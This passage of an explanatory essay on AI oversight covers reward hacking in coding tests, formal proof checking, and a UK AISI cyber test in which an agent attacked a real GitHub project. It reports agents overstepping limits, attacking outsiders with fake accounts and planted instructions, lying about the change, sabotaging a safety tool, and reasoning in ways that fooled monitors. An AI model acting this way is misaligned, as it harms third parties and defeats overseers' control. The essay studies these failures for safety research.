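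A measured cheating rate also depends on how well the experimenters can detect cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search agents' trajectories for actions that broke the rules. The institute tested this monitor on known examples of cheating but still treats the measured rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

A model that cheats often can be useful in an oversight experiment because it supplies realistic bad work for the judge to catch. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would produce only about eight examples in 1,000 runs. Experimenters would then need many more runs, or would have to prompt a model to cheat, and prompted cheating, like other planted faults, may differ from natural faults.

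### What a model learns from cheating

Learning to cheat on coding tasks may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors. Although nobody had trained it to deceive, it pretended to share its developers' aims, and when the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

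After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming, so a test consisting only of conversations would have missed the problem. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was allowed worked better and greatly reduced its other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats despite a warning learns to be the sort of model that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission does not.

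Because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often models discover cheats by themselves. A later Anthropic experiment found more limited effects. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", readily cheated on graded tasks. On tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

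Both experiments suggest that faulty tests are a more serious problem in training than in measurement. If a test rejects every honest solution, as pylint's might, the model can earn a reward only by guessing, remembering or cheating, and reinforcement learning makes it do so more often. Auditing the tests therefore protects the model's behaviour as well as the accuracy of its scores.

The results also complicate the use of code as a testbed, because an experiment on code usually looks like a graded task. Hacker Opus would probably behave worse in such an experiment than in ordinary use. An experimenter could estimate the difference by giving a model the same task with and without signs of a grader, and scoring both versions with tests the model never sees.

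## Machine-checked proofs and the choice of what to prove

Formal proof is the strongest oracle available for code and mathematics. It covers every case, while a hidden test suite covers a limited number, and it verifies the reasoning, while an answer key checks only the final number. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, usually by a computer because there are so many steps.

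In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Twelve referees studied the proof for four years and were still only 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. A machine-checked version then took about 20 work-years. AI has made such projects much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

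### How a proof checker works

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.

1. Write the two numbers as a + a and b + b.
2. Their sum is (a + a) + (b + b).
3. Rearranging gives (a + b) + (a + b).
4. The sum therefore has the required form, with a + b as k.

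Lean requires a justification for every step. Step 3, for example, has to use laws of addition that follow from the definition of addition. If step 4 contained a + 2b, the equation would not hold and Lean would reject the proof.

A small program called the *kernel* makes this decision. Authors usually write proofs with shortcuts, which a much larger part of Lean expands into elementary steps. The kernel checks the result, so nobody has to trust the larger part or the author. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, since the checker will reject the invalid attempt and the model will have to try again. A confident defence, which could sway the judge in the earlier debates about Lean problems, has no effect on the kernel.

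A supervisor learns much more from an acceptance than from a rejection. When the kernel rejects a proof, the claim may still be true, and some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. A supervisor who accepts only proven work will therefore accept very few false claims but may reject many true ones.

### What a user still has to trust

A valid proof shows that a formal statement follows from certain axioms and definitions. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the checker, the axioms and the definitions, and believe that the formal statement means what its author intended.

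A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, often in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Breitner went further and wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof.

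An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and authors can add more. A dishonest author could declare the desired theorem as an axiom, but this is easy to detect because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Deciding whether an unusual assumption is reasonable takes more work. An Ethereum Foundation audit of one Lean project had to catalogue what the project assumed and what it proved, starting from the foundations.

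Definitions can mislead even when every word looks familiar. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. A formal version about Lean's natural numbers looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof still succeeds.

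A sorting program shows how easily this can happen. Suppose its *specification*, the statement of what the program should do, requires only that the output be in ascending order. This program meets it:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has no items in the wrong order, so the kernel would accept a proof that the output is always sorted. The program is as useless as the refund function that recognised its test orders, but this one has a valid proof. Stricter specifications rule out more bad outputs. For the input 3, 1, 3, they allow the following:

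| Specification | An output that meets it |
|---|---|
| In order | An empty list |
| In order, with as many items as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with as many items and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, with each value as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the last one guarantees a correctly sorted list, and even that does not limit how long the program takes. A program could try every arrangement of the items until it found one in order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, and trying a billion of them per second could take 77 years.

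### How outsiders certified the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge admitting to having released the proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, nevertheless certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

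The part that people had to read was very short. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number s and returns another. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement of it is

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The statement excludes the negative even numbers because they are known zeros outside the hypothesis. It also excludes 1, where ζ has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib therefore assigns one. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, but experts had already vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement 20 months before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

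Computers did the rest. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded these results on the day of the release:

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Is Mathlib unaltered? | Compare 8,322 files with the official copies | Identical |
| Are there extra axioms? | List every axiom the theorem uses | Only the three standard ones |
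| Is this the right theorem? | Compare it with a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib | Match |
| Is the proof valid? | Run independently written checkers | All that had finished and could process the proof accepted it |

The comparisons with Mathlib matter because someone could secretly change the definition of ζ, and the short statement would look the same but mean something else. Compiling Lean code can also run hidden commands, so outsiders ran the final checks on an exported copy that contained only the proof. One checker took 28 minutes and con-leche took just over three. Lean's own kernel was still running when Sutherland last updated the log, but the Lean and Mathlib communities included it among the successful checks the next day.

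Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent made by the company whose model had found the proof. This connection matters little, because dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file, and anyone could run the checkers on it. It would have been a serious weakness if the checks had relied on Claude's assessment of the proof.

Anyone can repeat the full comparison on a computer with enough memory, and Sutherland recommends about 100 GB. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic provided temporary access to a much larger one. A supervisor who does not need to understand the work may still need equipment, and in this case the company whose work was under review supplied it.

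A later version of the Riemann proof has 76,000 lines. It is more than 200 times shorter than the earlier one, so it is easier to read for mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true. The certification did not depend on readability, since nobody had needed to read the proof.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

Most software has no famous one-line statement to prove, so someone has to choose what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a software verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz tests software by *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether anything goes wrong.

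The proofs cover 239 *entry points*, the places where fuzz tests feed inputs into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the compiled test program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. The kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, checked the proofs, which are too long for anyone to have reviewed by hand. They run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026).

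The work also exposed bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude patched such bugs and then wrote proofs for the corrected code.

The guarantees apply to single-threaded programs running on mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Keles approves of proofs about compiled programs because they remove the need to trust the compiler, but notes that both models still need checking. Faults can also lie in software outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib, which revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that supports Lean programs as they run.

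The property is also weak. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, much as the empty list satisfied the weak sorting specification. The proof also would not show whether a patch had removed a useful feature along with a bug. The proof of the seL4 operating system kernel establishes much more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that it shows that about 8,700 lines of code do exactly what their specification requires, but that experts spent years on that specification. Specifying that a library does not crash takes far less thought, and the same property can be used for every library.

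EconoTimes credits Anthropic with expressing the fuzz tests as formal properties, whereas RBC-Ukraine credits Claude. Both agree that the fuzz tests already existed. The people who wrote the tests had therefore decided which parts of each library to exercise, and Claude could not pick something easier. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that no test reaches. Anthropic is publishing some of the successful proofs along with specifications that Claude failed to prove, so outsiders can see part of what remains unproved.

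### Let people check the question

In both cases, supervisors could accept work far too long for them to read. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes this as a general method of scalable oversight, in which people check the question and machines check the answer. Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a very long proof, so checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof. The supervisor's task stays manageable even if AI-written arguments become far longer and more difficult.

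Theorem makes a similar case for software in *lf-lean*. If people write one general specification for a class of tasks, AI can complete any number of them without further human effort. This suits tasks with a common standard, such as translating thousands of proofs from Rocq to Lean, but it suits the refund system less well. The specification "never refund more than the customer paid" allows a function that always refunds nothing. To rule that out, the shop has to decide how vouchers, rounding and partial returns should work, and someone has to express each decision formally, with new decisions needed for the next feature.

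Miranda recognises that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof, and that the person checking has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. The argument therefore depends on how often formal statements are wrong and how often people notice the errors.

### How often formal statements miss their intent

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, have collected several measurements of how well AI models write the statements to be proved. In one study, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. 89.5% of the agent's statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of the same set, about a third of the statements that compiled had the wrong meaning.

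In another test, models described existing software in TLA+, a language for modelling systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. When Claude described a program that used Raft, a well-known method, it largely reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. This passed every automatic check but had little to do with the program.

Cornish and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the original mathematics is wrong. In an example that Tolmach and Klaus take from this work, a model received the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. A faithful formal version would be false and so unprovable. The model's version instead declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the kernel would accept a proof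 that the answer is 51.

Someone who used this model to check another AI's mathematics would see a wrong step certified as correct. Cornish and colleagues found such silent changes in every specially trained translation model they tested, most often in the models that were best at translating correct statements. A developer who chose a model by its results on correct mathematics could therefore pick one of the worst for finding errors.

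These results count strongly against letting the same AI write both the statement and the proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent has an incentive to weaken the statement if its reward depends on completing the proof. The results count less against Miranda's proposal, in which a person checks the statement, because they measure how often models make mistakes, not how often people would miss them. Leaving the check to another model seems risky, since language-model judges in a study of program specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

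There is less evidence about people. Buzzard thinks that a mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake about zero in the formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, but many statements are much longer. A recent formal proof classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups carefully. In the Xena post, Buzzard says the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, such as leaving out a group, but no evidence against errors that would make it easier to prove.

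Readers can also assume too much about what a formal proof covers. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

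Human experts also write faulty specifications. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the company Cryspen's specification for an encryption method had since August 2024 computed a different function from the one in the official standard. Checking the proof that the program matched the specification could have exposed the mismatch, but the project had marked that proof as accepted without checking it. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with Cryspen, so this is one side's account.

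Some errors are easier to find by testing the specification than by reading it. A reviewer could check whether the sorting specification accepts an empty list, or whether any number satisfies the assumption 3ˣ = 5. For software, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a case where reading is still necessary. FlashProve produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, so someone has to review the Lean statements by hand.

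All of these checks assume that people can say what they want. Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be formalized. Keles is more doubtful about software that people use directly, such as a user interface, because no single notion of correctness applies to it. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. A shop could specify the exact amount of every refund but would struggle to specify what makes a reply to an angry customer tactful.

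## A coding agent that attacked a real software project

A test or proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not whether an agent had any right to run it. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. On 23 October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic, which made the model, published its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

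### The test

The agent, which ran on Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated computer network. The task required hacking, so attacks on the permitted parts of the network were expected. The institute gave the agents internet access so they could find tools as a real attacker would. To measure the models' full ability, it also turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), nobody told the models to avoid the internet.

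UK AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

Some of the tasks were faulty because their instructions prohibited attacking a part of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part in 7 of the 10 runs with such instructions.

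### What the agent did

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target network installed software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It planned a *supply-chain attack*, which means corrupting software the target is expected to install.

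Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and submitted a change containing hidden malicious code. It also planted instructions meant to mislead other people's AI coding assistants. When an outside developer warned that the change was malicious, Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes one fake account that claimed to have reviewed the code and another that thanked the first for its independent review. The maintainer rejected the change. The run lasted 34.5 hours and ended only when the agent reached its limit on text.

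Early in the run, Mythos 5 ruled out a method because causing real-world harm was "completely off the table", according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*. Later, it wrote that "the consequences are genuine" because this was the real GitHub, but carried on.

The institute reported no real-world harm. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* adds that some of the 19 actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. Luck and other people's vigilance helped prevent harm, since a less careful maintainer might have accepted the change.

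### Three questions that one score merges

The score on such a task depends only on whether the agent submits the right flag. It therefore merges three questions: whether the code works, whether the agent was entitled to run it, and who bears the effects. The answers differed between the actions open to an agent with the faulty instructions:

| Action | Would it work? | Was it permitted? | Who would bear the effects? |
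|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the permitted part of the network | No | Yes | Nobody outside the test |
| Attack the forbidden part | Yes, it was the intended solution | No | Nobody outside the test |
| Corrupt the GitHub project | Perhaps on its users' computers, but it would not lead to the flag | No | The maintainer and users |

An agent that took the forbidden route and found the flag would get full marks. An agent that attacked the GitHub project for 34 hours would get zero, and so would one that noticed the fault, stopped and reported it. Better hidden tests would not distinguish the last two, because tests check what an agent produces and these two differ only in what they did.

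The code alone does not show whether someone had permission to run it, because a security company may legitimately run the same program against a client that has hired it to look for weaknesses. Even a permitted action can affect people who did not agree to it. The owner of the shop in the earlier examples can let an agent change the shop's refund system, but cannot consent on behalf of other shops to a change in a payment library that they all use.

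Models can respond to one of these considerations and not the other. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of separate incidents in which faulty test set-ups had left Claude models connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Clues that the internet was real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

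### Replaying the attack with more information

One possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It had called the people it was targeting "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the run from the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change.

A model can process only a limited amount of text, so on long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, first replacing misleading words such as "personas" and then adding up to 16 clarifications. For example, they added that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, that the attack would affect real people and that it would not lead to the flag.

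From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation. A second AI model simulated the results of the first model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section with an order not to attack as its heading, and in that section they also told the model to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

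An explicit prohibition reduced the number of attacks from 25 to 3, while facts about the victim had no effect. It is alarming that three attacks still occurred after a direct order. The large drop may be somewhat reassuring to developers, but nobody can list in advance every third party an agent should leave alone.

The replays have other limits. A run counted as "continuing the attack" if the model either prepared for a harmful action or attempted one. All of the runs started from the same moment in one transcript, so they show how reliably Mythos 5 continued from that point but not how often it would reach it. The edited summary contradicted itself because it still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model may have been following its old plan without weighing the new facts.

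Starting an attack seems to differ from continuing one. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a chosen point, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

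### What the model said and what it did

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack instead of letting it continue, its answers kept improving with more clarifications. After about four, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The attack rate stayed the same, so for Mythos 5 in this situation, a correct answer about the attack did not predict whether it would attack.

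Among the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 said that the attack would cause harm and did not attack. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also said this but often attacked. Testing these models only with questions could not have distinguished Opus 5.5 from the rest.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

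This finding suggests that ignorance can't fully explain the attacks, since the model could draw the right conclusion from the information it had. But Mythos 5 may not have had that conclusion in mind as it attacked, because during the task it had to raise the issue of harm without being asked. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some attacks may therefore reflect inattention to the harm, and others knowing disregard for it. Researchers could try to separate the two by asking the question during the task, leaving the answer in the record and seeing whether the model still attacks. If it stopped, developers could build such questions into long tasks.

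Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of the training.

### Reasons that pointed one way

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted by the test's designers, but many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the designers must have provided this one. In some answers, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although that was the correct year.

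Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 such arguments and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. That comparison is partly circular, because all 15 support the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and so are unlikely to appear in answers that treat the maintainer as real. Better evidence comes from questioning Mythos 5 after every turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, a growing share of its answers stated that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what the agent had seen in those runs and judged that the new evidence pointed away from any link with the exercise in 18 runs and towards a link in only one.

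The institute calls this *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. It suspects that training rewarded such reasoning when it led to success, but calls its evidence indirect. Anthropic's September analysis used a similar term, *biased reasoning*, and also described *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm in pursuit of a task. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued. That counts against the institute's suspicion, although the bias could have come from an earlier stage of training. Anthropic has records that the institute lacks, but it is also investigating its own product. The testing group METR is to review the transcripts independently.

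Anthropic also withdrew an earlier explanation. In July, it had said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets in the first incidents because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements.

Bad reasoning can also mislead a supervisor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for sabotage and recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Python incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is a false acceptance like those in the debate experiments, except that the agent was not rewarded for persuading anyone. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

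### Newer models and recognition of being tested

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios in which the agent had a permitted target and a summary of many failed attempts to attack it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
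|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, so the incident was not a fluke. A low rate is not always reassuring. The last column shows that GPT-5.5 never tried mainly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

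Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. Anthropic reported in its September analysis that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Another possible cause, according to the institute, is that the newer models more often recognised that someone was testing their conduct. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

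Suspecting a *simulation* can have the opposite effect. A model that thinks no real people are involved may attack more readily than it would if it thought the situation was real, so the test would overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. But models can be wrong about this, as Mythos 5 was in July. OpenAI found that models reasoned they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use. The institute therefore recommends treating misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

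Experimenters also can't just discard the runs in which a model mentions a test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards what the task was for, it said the task was an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or the model may have suspected a test all along without writing it down. The replays therefore show that newer models attacked less in these tests, but not why, or whether they would also attack less elsewhere.

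### How unusual the test was

An agent in ordinary use rarely has orders to hack something, open internet access, no cyber safeguards and a task with no permitted solution all at once. In its September analysis, Anthropic said such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. It also said that before these incidents it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, but the underlying failures are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents.

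The institute's experiments cannot settle that last point because they all involved cybersecurity challenges, and 9 runs out of 43 don't give a rate for any other kind of work. The incident does show that a capable agent can deceive real people for hours in pursuit of an assigned task, without being told to. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run. Those measures protect outsiders even if nobody finds out why Mythos 5 kept going.

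## What these results imply for agents in the open world

Developers have to infer from results on tasks such as code and mathematics whether an oversight method will work on an open-world agent, which acts on real systems and people. Failures on those tasks are usually more informative than successes, but neither are conclusive.

### Failure on checkable tasks

Arcadia Alignment argued for starting with checkable tasks on the grounds that a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. This assumes that fuzzy tasks pose all the difficulties of checkable tasks and more. By similar logic, the group considers success in best-of-n selection necessary but not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning, so it can drop a protocol that fails this cheaper test before paying for a training run.

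How much failing a test should count against a method depends on how reliably good methods pass it. Suppose 20 of 100 methods would work on fuzzy tasks, and 32 of the other 80 would still pass a test on mathematics.

| Good methods that pass the test | Chance that a method works if it passes | Chance that it works if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 37% | 2% |
| 12 of 20 | 27% | 14% |

If the numbers in the top row hold, a developer can safely discard any method that fails, but if those in the bottom row hold, doing so would throw away 8 of the 20 good methods.

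Kenton and colleagues give one reason a good method might do badly on mathematics. They told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The correct count is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67, because 16 numbers are divisible by both. The proposer writes 50 + 34 − 17 = 67, and the critic objects that there are only 33 multiples of 3. The judge can confirm this in seconds, since 3 × 34 is 102. But the error doesn't show whether 67 is right, and the judge can no longer trust the rest of the solution, so it has to do the whole count itself.

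On many fuzzy tasks, the objection alone would be enough to reject the work. An accountant who found the same mistake in a report would send it back, even if the total happened to be correct. Scoring mathematics by the final answer may therefore understate how much debate helps on other tasks, although Kenton and colleagues did not measure by how much.

Arcadia Alignment's own experiments show other ways to fail the test. To save money, the group turned off the debaters' private reasoning. Critics then often listed several faults and withdrew them one by one before finding the real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust them. The group also suspects that its questions were too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but did harm on Lean proofs, so if the group had tested only Lean, it would have rejected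 a protocol that worked on the other two.

A single failure is therefore not enough evidence to justify "almost certainly". The argument is much stronger when a method fails on several kinds of task for a reason that also applies to fuzzy tasks, such as a proposer learning to flatter the judge.

### Success on checkable tasks

The debate training at Google DeepMind reduced reward hacking on mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues list reasons it might not do so elsewhere. One is that fuzzy tasks lack an objective truth for the judge to check arguments against. A judge that doubts a calculation can redo it, and the judge in the main experiment could solve about two thirds of the problems without help. A judge deciding whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful has nothing to recalculate, and may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

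The judge and the proposer were also similar in design and training. A person overseeing a far more capable AI, or a weak trusted model overseeing a much stronger one, might fail in ways that never occur between two Gemini models. Kenton and colleagues reply that the similarity is realistic if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, which they may well do and which is the team's best guess in their post about the experiment. A single attempt at a long agent task can run to millions of tokens, far too much for people to judge quickly, so people would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

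This is a good answer to the objection that the experiment was unrealistic, but it does not show that the arrangement would be safe. Models of similar design may share blind spots in real development too. The audits also face the original problem, because an auditor has to recognise wrong verdicts on tasks that have no answer key.

Debate also requires both debaters to try as hard as they can to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that AIs that were already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that would not collude and train them in a way that keeps them from starting to. The mathematics experiments could not test this condition, since nothing suggests that the models had a common aim to hide. The condition matters more for capable agents. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 invented a reviewer to vouch for its own code, and a model that can do that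 could presumably also act as a lenient critic.

### From small gaps to large ones

If each generation judges the next, oversight of a very capable model depends on a chain of judgements across small gaps in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often such chains would hold. They had language models play four games in which a *guard* tries to stop an attacker, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. They used the Elo system from chess, in which a guard rated G beats an attacker rated H with probability

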